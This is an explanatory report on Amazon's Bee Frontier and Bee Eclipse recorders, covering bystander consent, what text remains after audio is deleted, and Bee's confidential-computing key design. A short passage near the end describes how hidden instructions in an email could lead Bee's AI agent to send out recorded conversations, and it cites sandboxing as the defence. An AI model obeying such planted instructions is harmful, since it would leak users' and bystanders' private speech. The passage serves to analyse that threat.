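# Privacy Promises and Bystander Consent in Amazon's Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse Recorders

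## What are the Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse, and what has Amazon promised about privacy?

The Bee Frontier and the Bee Eclipse are small recorders that pick up nearby conversations. AI software turns the speech into written summaries, to-do lists and reminders. Amazon (2026) announced both on 15 October 2026 under the brand of Bee, a startup it had bought the year before. The Frontier goes on the wrist or clips to clothing, and the Eclipse attaches to the back of a phone. Their competitors include Meta's Muse Charm pendant and devices from many startups, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon launches two new portable AI listening devices* (2026).

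People buy a device like this to help them remember things. The customers Bee chose to quote on its website include one with a hearing impairment and one with ADHD, who both say it helps them in daily life. But a useful memory of a conversation includes what other people said, and they did not buy the device or agree to its use. In response to privacy concerns, Amazon says that it deletes the audio as soon as software has processed it, and that only the customer can read the resulting text. Amazon makes these promises to its customers. Whether they also protect other people within range of the microphones is a separate question, as is whether the law lets the customer record those people at all.

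### The hardware and the subscription

The Frontier costs $74.99 and went on sale the day it was announced. It is a soft silicone band with two microphones, noise filtering, a single button and an indicator light. Amazon says its battery lasts up to seven days. It has no screen and does not track the wearer's health, so its only function is to listen (Rao, 2026, *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*). The Eclipse costs $99.99, is about the size of a credit card and runs for more than 21 days on a charge. It attaches magnetically to phones that support Qi2 or MagSafe (Romero, 2026, *Amazon launches two Bee AI recorders to remember everything you say*). At launch, Amazon said only that the Eclipse would be "available soon".

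Phone calls are a large part of the Eclipse's purpose. In Amazon's example, a customer planning a holiday on a call with family or friends switches on the Eclipse to keep track of arrival times and favourite restaurants. Bee's website advertises AI that "processes both sides of every call".

The free service, Bee Basic, captures conversations, summarises them and stores the results for 14 days. The paid one, Bee Pro, costs $11.99 a month or $99 a year after a free month. According to Bee's help page, it includes unlimited storage, full transcripts, suggested to-dos, daily summaries, a desktop app, and "insights and patterns" drawn from many conversations. Bee Pro also connects to email, calendars, photos, health data, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and Amazon's shop. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon's new AI devices can listen to conversations* that the shop connection turns products people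 mention in conversation into suggestions on Amazon.com, but only for subscribers who opt in.

Most of that list is ordinary upselling, but two items affect privacy. Subscribers can read full transcripts of what other people said and keep them indefinitely. Rao describes transcripts as a feature of the apps without mentioning that they are limited to subscribers, but Bee's own comparison of the two plans, a more direct source, lists only summaries for Basic users. Software presumably still has to transcribe Basic users' conversations before summarising them.

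### From Bee to Amazon

Bee, legally Bluush Inc., began as a San Francisco startup led by its co-founder and chief executive, Maria de Lourdes Zollo, and raised $7 million in 2024. Its first device was a bracelet called the Bee Pioneer. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Security Boulevard's *Amazon AI Privacy Panic* (2025), the bracelet cost $49.99 plus $19 a month in the summer of 2025 and recorded everything it heard unless the user muted it. Zollo announced the sale to Amazon on LinkedIn in July 2025, and neither side disclosed the price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon buys wearable AI device maker Bee for an undisclosed sum* (2025). People who bought a Pioneer before the October 2026 launch keep its existing features without paying for Bee Pro.

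Bee's privacy terms changed after Amazon bought it. In a January 2026 post on Amazon's site, Zollo wrote that the team had added "a new layer of privacy" since joining Amazon, so that only the customer, and not Bee or Amazon, could access transcripts and summaries. If that layer was new, Bee's protection before the purchase was weaker. Bee's product page for the Pioneer is consistent with this. It offers "encryption at rest and in transit", which protects data in storage and as it crosses a network but does not by itself stop the company that runs the servers from reading it.

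In 2019 the press reported that thousands of people were listening to what customers had said to Alexa. A class action over the practice is still running, and Amazon denies wrongdoing, according to BNN Bloomberg. A promise that nobody at the company can read or hear a customer's conversations would obviously appeal to people who remember those reports.

### In what sense the devices are "always listening"

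Romero calls the Eclipse an "always-listening" device. Panos Panay, the head of Amazon's devices business, said something similar on launch day: "They listen to your whole day." Amazon's announcement instead emphasizes the button that customers use to control when Bee processes audio. These accounts are compatible because the devices listen continuously while they are on, and the user decides when they are on.

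Unlike a smart speaker such as the Amazon Echo, which waits for a wake word before it treats speech as a request, a Bee device has no wake word. Once the user presses the button, the software processes whatever speech the microphones pick up until the user presses it again or the device switches itself off.

The hardware does not force recording to stop early. Bee said the Pioneer's battery lasted more than 160 hours, nearly a full week, and on that basis advertised "continuous AI presence". Amazon says the Frontier is built to last a full week "without interruption". The Eclipse has three times the battery life.

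By default, the Pioneer stops recording after a period of silence, which its owner can choose from a list that runs from 5 minutes to 24 hours. The default period was 15 minutes, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare*. For the Frontier, Amazon's announcement gives only examples ("5 minutes, 15 minutes, etc."), and Rao mentions 10 and 15 minutes. These short periods look much like the Pioneer's, but neither source gives the longest one, so it is unclear whether a user can still choose 24 hours. Amazon also wrote that customers "can configure" the automatic stop, which doesn't establish whether it is on by default.

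The upper limit may matter less than it seems, because the timer counts silence. In an empty flat, a 15-minute setting ends the capture 15 minutes after people stop talking. The automatic stop works worst in the places with the most people. A café or an open-plan office may never be quiet long enough to trigger it, so a user who has forgotten about the device could go on capturing other people's talk for hours. How often this happens depends on what the software treats as sound, and the noise filtering might help.

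In a talk published by AI Engineer, a conference series for software developers, a member of the Bee team called the device "essentially a microphone that records everything". The speaker estimated that one person captures about ten million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) a year. That is about 20,000 words a day, at the usual rate of roughly three words to four tokens. The speaker also said that within the first week, people tend to tell friends and family extremely sensitive things while the device is on.

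### The people and the text

Suppose two friends have lunch in a busy restaurant and one of them is wearing a Frontier. Amazon mentions this kind of setting, "a crowded restaurant or open office", when it describes the noise filtering. The friend wearing the Frontier is the *user*, the person who owns the device and switches it on. Anyone else whose speech the device picks up is a *bystander*. The friend across the table is a *conversation partner*, a bystander who is talking with the user. The couple at the next table are *overheard strangers*, bystanders whose conversation does not include the user.

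Amazon markets uses that depend on what other people say to the user. In one example, the user asks Alexa for the name of a book that a friend suggested, so the useful information comes from the friend. Strangers' overheard speech is not useful in this way. Amazon says the Frontier's filtering lets it "take note of what matters and ignore what doesn't", but that claim is about noise and relevance and does not promise to leave strangers out.

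The software makes two kinds of text. A *transcript* is the written version of the audio. *Derived data* is whatever the software then makes from transcripts: summaries, to-dos, remembered facts and insights about people. Derived data can be quite intimate. In the January post, Zollo described a feature called Daily Insights, which looks for trends in how the user is feeling and for "shifts in your relationships". The other person in a relationship may well be a bystander.

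Recording laws divide in a similar way. Under *one-party consent*, a person may record a conversation if one participant agrees, and that participant can be the person recording. Under *all-party consent*, every participant has to agree or at least be told. Both rules depend on who is taking part in the conversation, so a friend at the table and a stranger at the next one can have different legal positions even though the same microphones picked them both up.

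### Seven promises

Amazon and Bee have made seven privacy promises across the launch announcement, Bee's website, Zollo's January post and a launch-day message from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

1. Software processes the audio at once and then deletes it. Amazon's wording is "audio is processed in real time then deleted".
2. Nobody keeps the audio or passes it on. On all Bee devices, Amazon wrote, audio "is never stored, cannot be accessed or shared".
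3. Encryption protects the customer's conversations. On its website Bee describes this as "encryption that only you control".
4. Only the customer has access. Bee's website again: "Not even Amazon can access your data unless you choose to share it." Jassy's message, which Free Press Journal's *Amazon Launches Bee Frontier And Bee Eclipse AI Devices* (2026) quoted, includes the words "only you can see your data".
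5. The customer can delete personal data, including transcripts and summaries, "at any time". Zollo wrote this in January on Amazon's site, and the company repeated the substance of it at launch.
6. A light is visible whenever the device is on. For the Frontier, Amazon promised "a visible indicator light that signals when it's on", and it described a similar light on the Eclipse.
7. The user gets a prompt "to gain permission from call participants each time a recording is started".

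Promises 1 and 2 cover only sound. They allow summaries to be kept for 14 days on the free plan, and summaries and full transcripts to be kept for as long as the user likes on the paid one. Amazon's wording here is a little evasive. In its announcement, Amazon mostly describes Bee as "processing audio" or "summarizing a conversation", which suggests something temporary, but in promise 7 it calls the activity a recording. "Recording" seems to me the right word in ordinary English, since a lasting written account of what somebody said is a record of it.

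Promise 3 is stronger than the Pioneer page's "encryption at rest and in transit" because it covers who controls the encryption as well as where the data is encrypted, but it does not name a method. Rao reports that both new devices rely on Bee Private Compute, a secure environment whose contents no one, including Amazon, can access. Software has to read a transcript to summarise it, so promises 3 and 4 depend on how that environment works.

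Promise 4 makes an exception when the customer chooses to share. The exception may never apply to a user who doesn't connect Bee to anything, but it could cover a good deal for a subscriber who links it to Alexa, Gmail and the Amazon shop. Either way, the user makes the choice, even when the words are a bystander's. The user also controls deletion under promise 5, so a conversation partner who regrets a remark has to ask the user to delete it.

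Only promises 6 and 7 concern bystanders, and they do so indirectly. The prompt goes to the user, who may ignore it, and Amazon's wording mentions people on a call but not people in a room. *Amazon's new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Jeff Williams, a former security engineer at Amazon's cloud business, objected the day after the launch that the light and the prompt reach the wearer and not the people being recorded. Amazon replied by pointing to the automatic shutoff and its reminders to ask permission.

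On the product page for the Pioneer, an older device, Bee also promised buyers that it would not train AI models on their data, sell it, or share it with third parties, and that it would have regular outside security audits. These commitments may not apply in the same form to the Frontier and the Eclipse. Bee's *Privacy Notice* page now shows Amazon's general notice, which covers the company's services as a whole.

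## What remains after the audio is deleted?

Amazon promises to delete only the audio, so text made from it can remain for years afterward. How much deletion protects a bystander depends on how soon the audio is deleted and what text the software has produced by then.

### From the microphone to the transcript

At the restaurant lunch, the Frontier's two microphones pick up the user, the friend and probably some of the next table. The device does little else. Bee designed its hardware to work with a phone, as its co-founders explained in Latent Space's early 2025 podcast interview, *Bee AI*.

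Where speech becomes text is less clear. In January 2025 the founders said that the phone transcribed the audio in real time, according to Android Authority's *I tried a new AI wearable at CES 2025 and actually came away impressed* (2025). Language models from Bee, OpenAI and Google then processed the transcript. The system has since changed. Bee engineer Steve Korshakov (2026) told a conference audience in *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence* that Bee now runs its own models on servers in Amazon's cloud, but he did not specify whether those models also transcribe speech.

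Some of the processing clearly happens on servers. On its Pioneer page, Bee says it is still testing models that run "directly on device." TechCrunch's *I tried Amazon's Bee wearable and am both intrigued and slightly creeped out*, a 2026 review of the Pioneer, reports that the company appears to have shown the YouTuber Becca Farsace a version that runs entirely locally, but that Amazon has given no update on it.

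Amazon can keep its promise whether the phone or Amazon's servers transcribe the audio. If the phone does it, the servers may receive only text, but otherwise they hold the voice of the friend at lunch for a while, and the friend depends on them to delete it.

Amazon also has not defined "real time" in seconds or minutes. Bee's *Your personal wearable AI* page uses the phrase "processed instantly and then deleted", also without a figure. Ethan Sutin, Bee's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Latent Space that the app shows a continuously updated summary of the current conversation, so some speech must become text quickly. The audio could still exist after transcription, for two practical reasons.

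A recorder or app that deletes audio may still need to store it temporarily, for two reasons. First, software may need a long stretch of sound to work out who is speaking. The maker of Hedy, a rival transcription app that keeps no recording by default, says the app processes speech "in real time", but also that some of its speech engines hold a whole session's audio in a temporary cache until processing ends. Second, if the user leaves the phone in another room and the connection drops, the recorder must either store what it picks up or lose it. Fieldy, another rival, then stores up to three hours of audio on the device before overwriting the oldest part. Bee does not appear to have published anything comparable about a buffer on its devices or in its phone app.

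Bee explains in the Pioneer's instructions that, by default, a double press of the button will "immediately process your current conversation", so some processing normally waits. That processing may need only the text, but if it also needs the sound, the audio of a two-hour lunch could survive until the lunch is over. The most natural reading of "instantly" is a few seconds, and Sutin did say that "nothing is persisted". But the few seconds are still an inference, as is any claim that no buffer exists.

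*Bee Here Now* (Siegler, 2026), a hands-on account of the Frontier, mentions in passing that Bee can make recordings as well as summaries. This is a more basic contradiction, since Amazon explicitly promises never to store audio, but Amazon's promise is better evidence because Siegler gave no details and may have meant transcripts.

### What the software writes down

Sutin described the rest of the process. The software first identifies the speakers. It recognizes the owner's voice from a training step during setup, and the owner can train it to recognize other people's voices. It then divides the day into conversations, using gaps in the talk and changes of subject. When a conversation ends, larger models process it again and write a summary, key points, possible to-dos and a description of the "general atmosphere and tone". At the end of the day, the owner gets an account of what happened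 and where. The software also builds up a list of facts about the owner, who can confirm or correct them.

That was the system in early 2025. Amazon describes much the same outputs for the new devices, so the steps are probably similar, but Amazon has not explained them. Korshakov added that the server software has a lasting memory and can keep working for days, even while the user's phone is offline. It can therefore keep deriving data from a conversation well after the conversation has ended.

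Deleting the audio removes some dangers. If the friend bursts into tears at lunch, nobody can play that back later. A thief who breaks into the user's account finds no recordings to clone voices from. The police cannot seize the audio, and future software cannot analyze the friend's voice for signs of illness or drinking.

The last of these protections is incomplete, because the summary may include the software's assessment of the mood, which remains after the audio is deleted. Sutin did not explain whether the software bases that assessment on the voices or only on the words.

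The text also contains what people said, when they said it and, if the software identified the speakers correctly, who said it. It may also show where they were. Android Authority saw one of Sutin's daily summaries, which included a map of the places he had been and a count of seven conversations. TechCrunch listed location among the permissions Bee needs to work well.

A *voiceprint*, a numerical description of a voice that can identify the speaker, may also remain. The software presumably keeps one to recognise its owner, and one for any friend or relative whose voice the owner teaches it. BGR noted that Bee's privacy notice of September 2025 included "voice patterns" among the data the company can collect. Siegler found that the new device worked out who various family members were, and their names, without being taught their voices. It may have compared voices, or it may just have heard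 people call each other by name.

Encryption limits who can read this text but not how long it is kept, and subscribers can keep all of it indefinitely. Bee has said only that users on the free plan, which has a 14-day limit, don't get transcripts. It has not said whether the system deletes the transcript after summarising it or keeps it, hidden from the user, for as long as the summary.

Users can delete data earlier, and Bee told Pioneer buyers that all deletions are "permanent and immediate". But according to AI Engineer, Bee's developer tool exports conversations, facts and tasks, which suggests that the system stores facts separately from the conversations they came from. Bee does not seem to have explained whether deleting a conversation also deletes the facts. A user might erase the whole lunch conversation at the friend's request and still have an entry about the friend's plan to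 change jobs.

### How much text a year of talk produces

Korshakov's estimate of about 27,400 tokens, or 20,500 words, a day is enough to calculate the size of this archive. That many words take roughly two and a quarter hours to say at 150 words a minute. The table compares the text with audio of the same speech. It assumes six bytes per word of text, including the space. For audio, it assumes two common ways of storing speech, compressed at 24 kilobits a second and uncompressed at 16,000 samples a second with two bytes per sample. Bee's own audio format may differ.

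| | One day | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 20,500 | 7.5 million |
| Time spent talking | 2 h 17 min | 833 hours |
| Size as text | 0.12 MB | 45 MB |
| Size as compressed audio | 25 MB | 9 GB |
| Size as uncompressed audio | 263 MB | 96 GB |

On these assumptions, the text is about 200 times smaller than the compressed audio and 2,100 times smaller than the uncompressed audio. Five years of text would take up less space than one day of uncompressed audio. Deleting the audio removes more than 99 percent of the data but keeps nearly all of the words.

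The transcript is also easier to search than the audio. Finding one remark in 45 megabytes of text takes moments, but to find it in 833 hours of audio, someone would have to listen to the recordings or transcribe them first. Sutin told Latent Space that people have had recorders and camcorders for a long time, but software that can find the important parts is new. If other people do half the talking, bystanders contribute 3.75 million words a year to one user's archive, or about 37 novels of 100,000 words each.

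All this assumes that every token comes from speech, which is doubtful. Korshakov spoke of what a person "captures", and Bee can also take in email and calendars. Sutin put his own output much higher, at around 200,000 tokens a day. If that were all speech, it would be 150,000 words, or almost 17 hours of nonstop talk. Unless the figure is wrong, it must include something else, perhaps emails or text that the software generates. If Korshakov counted the same way, the average user captures less than two and a quarter hours of speech a day. Half that much speech would still be more than 10,000 words.

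### No recording to check against

Deletion has a cost, too. Once the sound is gone, nobody can compare a disputed transcript with what people actually said.

Siegler used Bee in this kind of dispute. A hotel had charged for a bar drink that Siegler had not ordered, and Bee's summary of the conversation with the bartender matched Siegler's recollection. Siegler judged the summaries in general to be "Maybe not 100% accurate, but close enough for the purposes of aiding recall." That standard is reasonable for a memory aid but low for settling who owes money. The bartender presumably has no copy of the summary, and no recording exists that could prove it wrong.

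On the podcast, a host compared Bee to an instant replay for arguments with a spouse. Zollo replied that she values it as an objective point of view because an AI does not bring emotions to an argument. But it can still get words wrong, and reviewers have found several kinds of mistakes in Bee's output.

In her 2025 review, *I outsourced my memory to AI and all I got was fanfiction*, Victoria Song of The Verge found that the Pioneer tended to confuse real conversations with television shows, TikTok videos, music and films. Bee may have improved since. TechCrunch's reviewer left the device running through a showing of *Reservoir Dogs*, and it correctly labelled the evening "Tarantino Film Scene Analysis". One film is a limited test, though, and a famous one may be unusually easy to recognise.

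The same reviewer found the transcripts "a bit of a mess". Bee left out parts of a conversation, though "nothing huge", and the reviewer also noted earlier complaints that users usually had to enter other speakers' names by hand. Siegler's experience with family names suggests that the new device is better at this. In its troubleshooting advice for the Pioneer, Bee tells owners to retrain the software if it doesn't recognise their voice properly "even in quiet rooms". These are a few people's impressions, mostly of the older device, and none of the reviewers measured an error rate.

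For a bystander, the worst of these errors is probably a false attribution. Suppose a stranger at the next table says "I'm leaving my husband", and the software attributes the remark to the user's friend. The summary of the lunch would include the end of the friend's marriage. The software might suggest a to-do about getting in touch, and later insights about the friendship could build on the mistake. The user may not notice the error, since people wear a Bee to avoid having to remember everything themselves.

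Sutin told Latent Space that speaker identification matters because owners don't want their AI to attribute another person's words to them. An owner who spots such an error can correct it in the app. A friend who was recorded has no access to the app and may never learn that the entry exists. If the owner brings it up, the friend can deny it, but a written record made at the time may well seem more believable than the denial.

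Deletion also makes transcription errors harder to repair, because there will be no audio left to run through better speech recognition later. One of the podcast's hosts, who had built software that uses Bee's data, mentioned that users might want to reprocess the audio.

### How long rivals keep the sound

Several competitors keep audio, which makes errors easier to check but brings back the risks of storing people's voices. Limitless, which makes a recording pendant, says on its *Privacy* page that full recordings stay in a customer's account until the customer deletes them or closes the account. Customers can also set an automatic limit on how long the audio is kept, from one day to forever, and still keep the transcripts.

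Meta's smart glasses keep less of the day, but what they keep is more exposed. Under the *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), Meta by default stores recordings and transcripts of what wearers say to the assistant, along with any background sound, for up to a year. Trained reviewers listen to pitch-altered versions of some recordings. Meta also stores recordings from accidental activations, but deletes them within 90 days of detecting them. Any of these recordings could include a bystander's voice, but the notice covers exchanges with the assistant, not hours of ordinary conversation.

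One compromise is to keep the audio briefly. The privacy overview for Wispr's *Notetaker*, a program that transcribes meetings, limits audio storage to seven days after upload, while the transcripts and summaries remain. People therefore have a week to challenge a mistake while they can still check the recording. Seven days is also a definite period, unlike Amazon's "real time."

Platformer reported that Granola, a note-taking app that has never stored audio, is researching whether to delete word-for-word transcripts after a time and condense their contents into a working memory. If Bee did the same, a bystander's exact words would eventually disappear, but the software's conclusions about the bystander could remain, with no recording or transcript to check them against.

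## Who can read the transcripts?

Subscribers can read their own transcripts, and software on Amazon's servers can read them while processing them. Amazon has promised that nobody at the company can read them unless the customer chooses to share the text, but this is harder to confirm. For a friend recorded at lunch, this promise may matter more than the deletion of the audio.

The promise depends on who holds the encryption key, a long secret number that turns encrypted text back into readable text. Without the key, the text looks like random noise. A company that holds the key can read the data, whatever its policies are.

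### Who holds the key

*Encryption in transit* protects data as it crosses a network. The phone and the server agree on a temporary key for the connection, so whoever runs the restaurant's Wi-Fi cannot read a transcript as it passes. The server can read it because it has the same key. Techlore, a website about digital privacy, compares this kind of encryption to an armoured truck, which protects cargo between two locations but not after it arrives.

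*Encryption at rest* makes stored data useless to someone who steals a disk from the data centre, but the company normally keeps the key and can decrypt the data whenever it likes. Customers then depend on the company's rules. For example, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists on security, the transcription service Descript acknowledges that it is technically able to look at users' data and commits not to do so, with certain exceptions.

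*End-to-end encryption* means that only the users' own devices ever hold the key, so the company carries and stores data it cannot read. Messaging apps such as Signal work this way, and it suits them because they can deliver a message without reading it.

A note-taking service's server has to be able to read a transcript to summarise it. Beside, a company that transcribes phone calls, says it doesn't use end-to-end encryption because that would disable its transcription and summaries. Encryption in transit and at rest doesn't protect the text during processing. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that text sits unencrypted in the server's memory from the moment an AI model starts to process it.

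One way around the problem is to run the models on the phone, which Bee is still testing. Another is to compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls cryptographic computing. AWS notes that the hardware processing the data never has the key and reveals nothing about the data. But this method is generally far slower than ordinary computing, which makes it a poor fit for large language models. Bee chose a compromise in which the server processes unencrypted text but is designed to keep its owner from seeing that text.

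### How a phone can trust a server

The compromise relies on *confidential computing*, running software in a part of a server whose memory the server's operator should be unable to read. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. The program inside the protected area can therefore work with ordinary text, but an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

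This only helps if the phone can verify that the server works this way. So before sending anything, the phone requests an *attestation*, a signed proof of which software the server is running. The server's hardware computes a fingerprint of the software, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the program. The hardware signs the fingerprint, and the phone checks the signature.

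A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. A dishonest company could therefore write a special version of its server software that copies one customer's conversations, then tell that customer's phone to accept the special version's fingerprint. A *transparency log* makes this harder. It is a public record of software versions, and a company can add entries but cannot secretly change old ones. If phones accept only software in the log, the company has to list the special version there too, and somebody may notice it.

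Checking the log takes very little data. In the usual design, the log combines the fingerprints of its entries in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million, a server supplies about 20 fingerprints, since 2 multiplied by itself 20 times is roughly a million. At 32 bytes each, they total about 640 bytes.

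### Bee's design

Korshakov explained Bee's system at the AI Engineer World's Fair, held in San Francisco from 29 June to 2 July (AI Engineer, 2026). The sale to Amazon had made his job harder. As a startup, Bee rented servers from Amazon and could rely on the privacy guarantees that Amazon gives its cloud customers. After the sale, those guarantees were no longer enough, and Bee also had to guard against people inside Amazon.

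The key starts on the user's iPhone or Android phone, and only the phone stores it permanently. Users cannot switch the encryption off. When the phone connects to Bee's servers, the phone runs the attestation and checks that the server's software appears in a public log. Bee uses Sigstore, an open-source project for signing and recording software.

If everything matches, the phone sends its key to Bee's main service. This step distinguishes Bee from end-to-end encryption. The main service copies the key to selected servers inside the confidential-computing environment. Those servers can then keep working while the phone is off. Every server that has the key in memory must discard it after seven days.

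Bee cannot send readable text to an outside AI company without breaking this arrangement, so it runs its own models. The servers that run them must receive readable text to summarise it, but they don't receive the key. An attacker who broke into one of these servers could see what it was processing at that moment, but could not use the server to unlock the rest of the archive.

These measures would be pointless if a Bee engineer could install different software, so a separate part of Amazon, perhaps more than one team, manages the log and the signing of software. Bee builds that group's signing keys into its phone apps and servers, which reject anything the group has not signed. Korshakov said that changes also need approval from very senior employees. Because this process is slow, Bee splits each release into two steps, both of which leave a record. The slow step produces a base image, which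 contains the tools that measure the software on a server. A shorter document called a manifest then specifies what a particular server will run.

AI Engineer has published two transcripts of the talk. In one, the aim is that "no one outside of" Amazon can ship software unnoticed, while the other has "no one inside of" Amazon. The second is almost certainly right, because Korshakov had been talking about internal threats and went on to explain why his own team cannot make changes alone. That transcript also corrects an obvious error in the first, where Korshakov claims that our brains can stop the heart at will.

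The Frontier and the Eclipse very probably use this system. Rao named Bee Private Compute as the protection for both in the launch-day article. By early October, Amazon was already advertising an explainer on it, and promised to encrypt transcripts, summaries and to-dos "with keys only you control". Korshakov never used that name, but the arrangement of the keys sounds the same, and Bee is unlikely to have built a second system within four months.

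### One lunch, from Monday to Monday

When the user opens the Bee app, the phone requests the server's proofs, which arrive inside a digital certificate. The phone checks them against the log and then sends the server the key, probably without the user noticing.

Over lunch, the friend talks to the user about changing jobs. Software transcribes the conversation, either on the phone or on a server. If this happens on a server, the friend's voice should stay inside the same protected environment as the text, because Korshakov said that unencrypted data must not leave that environment.

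After lunch ends at half past two, a server that holds the user's key decrypts the transcript and sends the readable text to another server that runs an AI model. That server returns a summary and a suggested to-do about the friend's job search. The first server encrypts both with the user's key and stores them. That evening, the user reads the summary on their phone, which also has the key and can decrypt it.

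Then the user leaves for a week in the mountains and forgets the phone at home, where its battery runs out.

Bee's servers still have the key. On Wednesday they can reopen the lunch transcript to look for connections with earlier conversations, or to finish a task that the user set on Monday. Suppose Bee updates its server software on Thursday, while the user's phone is off and can't check the new version. Korshakov said that Bee builds the signing keys into its servers as well as its apps, which suggests that the servers check one another before passing on a user's key. If so, the user's phone may never have checked the software that reads the transcript on Friday.

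The seven days run out the following Monday, and the servers discard the key. The transcript of the lunch is still stored, but neither Amazon's staff nor Bee's software can open it. A few hours later, the user comes home, charges the phone and opens the app. The phone runs its checks and sends the key again, and the servers can again read the transcript of the lunch and presumably all earlier ones.

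Most people do not go a week without using their phones. Korshakov said a 24-hour limit would be too short because a user might not open the phone for a day, which implies that opening it gives the servers the key again. The servers may therefore have the key all year if someone opens the app every day, and the seven-day limit begins to matter only when that person stops.

It is also unclear what happens if a user permanently loses the phone. If the phone holds the only permanent copy of the key, the user loses the archive too. If the user can restore the archive on a new phone, there must be another copy of the key, perhaps in a backup, and the security of that copy matters just as much. Bee's new desktop app raises a similar question because it must also obtain either the key or readable text.

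### Could Amazon read it anyway?

An employee probably could not read the transcripts just out of curiosity. If the system works as Korshakov described it, an engineer who opened the database would find only encrypted text, and one who inspected a running server would find encrypted memory. The routine listening described in the 2019 reports about Alexa would not be possible. This would be a large improvement on a company policy that forbids employees from looking.

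The easiest way to read the transcripts is to open the app on the user's phone, which requires the phone and its passcode but no access to Amazon's systems. A thief with a locked phone would find it harder. How much harder depends partly on whether Bee keeps the encryption key in the phone's protected hardware, which Korshakov did not cover. But many people know their partner's passcode. For most bystanders, the user and the people close to the user are likelier readers than anyone at Amazon, and encryption does not stop them from reading the transcripts.

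Faulty software is a more serious problem for Amazon's claim, because text can leak even when every check succeeds. For example, the program writing the summary could crash and send an engineer an error report containing a few lines of the lunch conversation. The phone would still accept the software, because it has the right fingerprint and a proper entry in the log. Korshakov readily admitted that Bee's software has bugs. To limit them, the team wrote only about 20,000 lines of its own code, mostly for verifying attestations, in a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. It uses popular existing software for everything else. This is sensible, but the existing software includes whatever runs the AI models, and that software also handles readable text.

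The AI agent could also misuse what it reads. Bee can connect it to email and other services, and hidden instructions in an email might cause it to send out part of a conversation. Encryption wouldn't prevent this, because the agent has legitimate access to the text. When an audience member asked what stops an agent from doing damage, Korshakov said that in his experience only sandboxing works, which means confining the agent and withholding harmful abilities from it. He also wanted something between the agent and any outside change it tries to make. He did not describe the rules Bee applies when an agent wants to send information out.

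Deliberate misuse would take several people. A Bee engineer could write software that copies out conversations, but the separate team would have to sign it and senior employees approve it. Korshakov called such misuse "virtually impossible" at a company of Amazon's size. He is probably right about a rogue engineer, but his argument is much weaker if Amazon's management decides to copy conversations, since everyone involved works for Amazon. The log would still contain the new software's fingerprint, but outsiders couldn't tell from it what the software does.

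The phone app may be an easier target than the servers. Bee writes the app, which checks the attestation and contains the signing keys it trusts. A dishonest update could skip that check or send the key somewhere else. Such an update would be hard to aim at one person because Apple and Google normally distribute the same app to everyone, and security researchers could take the app apart and find the change. End-to-end encrypted messengers have the same weakness, so it is not a particular fault of Bee's. But it means the separation between Bee's team and the signing team protects users less than it seems to, unless somebody outside Bee's team also reviews the app.

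### The hardware underneath

Confidential computing requires users to trust a server's hardware instead of the people who run the server. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) describes the need for user trust as a fundamental challenge of the technology. Attestation can confirm that a server is genuine and its software unmodified, but that confirmation is reliable only if the hardware that signs it is trustworthy.

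Korshakov said that Bee runs on normal EC2 instances, the standard virtual machines that AWS rents out, but did not specify which of the available protections it uses. One is NitroTPM, which AWS built, so the proof that the server is trustworthy comes from Amazon. Some machines can instead use SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's processors, in which case AMD vouches for the hardware. A user who trusts AWS but not the Bee team might accept either, but someone who wants protection from Amazon as a whole should prefer AMD's proof.

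Researchers have also broken several generations of confidential-computing hardware. Some attacks run software on the same machine and infer secrets from small differences in timing or power use. Others need physical access, for example to attach equipment to the server's memory. Manufacturers fix many of the software attacks with updates, but they often exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. A burglar would struggle to reach a server in an Amazon data centre, but Amazon's own staff, whom Bee wants to keep out, would find it easier. In the worst case, an attacker extracts the hardware's signing key for attestations and can then make a fake server look genuine to every phone that checks.

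Large AI models usually run on graphics processors, and encrypting a server's main memory does not automatically protect text inside those separate chips. Some graphics processors have their own protections. Bee's model servers process readable text all day, so it would be useful to know whether they have these protections.

None of these attacks is easy, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used one against Bee. But the seven-day window makes each of them more dangerous, because an attacker who gets into a server that holds keys can collect the key of every user whose phone has connected in the past week. Korshakov spoke of a single key for each user and did not mention changing it regularly. If that key opens the user's whole archive, even a brief breach could expose years of conversations.

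Amazon's claim is therefore too strong if "cannot" means that no group of Amazon employees could ever read a transcript. The claim is credible if "cannot" means that nobody at Amazon can read one in the ordinary course of work, or alone, or without changing software that others have to approve.

### Amazon's other system, for Ring

Amazon uses a similar system for its Ring security cameras, which it distinguishes from end-to-end encryption. The Ring system, called Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE), began to reach customers in September 2026. Amazon explained that the cloud temporarily holds a copy of the keys in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a server, to run features such as smart alerts, and then deletes the copy. Under end-to-end encryption, which Ring still offers as an option, only the customer's devices have access to the keys, and the cloud features stop working.

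By that standard, Bee does not have end-to-end encryption. Amazon does not seem to claim that it does, but "keys only you control" could easily give a customer that impression. The user decides whether to use Bee, but once the phone has sent the key, Bee's software controls that copy of it for up to seven days, and Korshakov mentioned no button for taking it back.

Ring offers its customers more than Bee does in some ways. Each camera's keys change every five minutes, TechSpot reported, so a stolen key opens very little footage. Ring deletes its copy after 24 hours, according to Slashdot's *Ring Says New Encryption Limits What It Can Give Police*. Amazon has also published a white paper on the system. Bee looks stronger in other ways. Korshakov said explicitly that readable text stays inside the protected environment and that the phone checks a public log before it releases the key. Amazon's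 announcement for Ring promises strict conditions on access to the keys but doesn't mention such a check.

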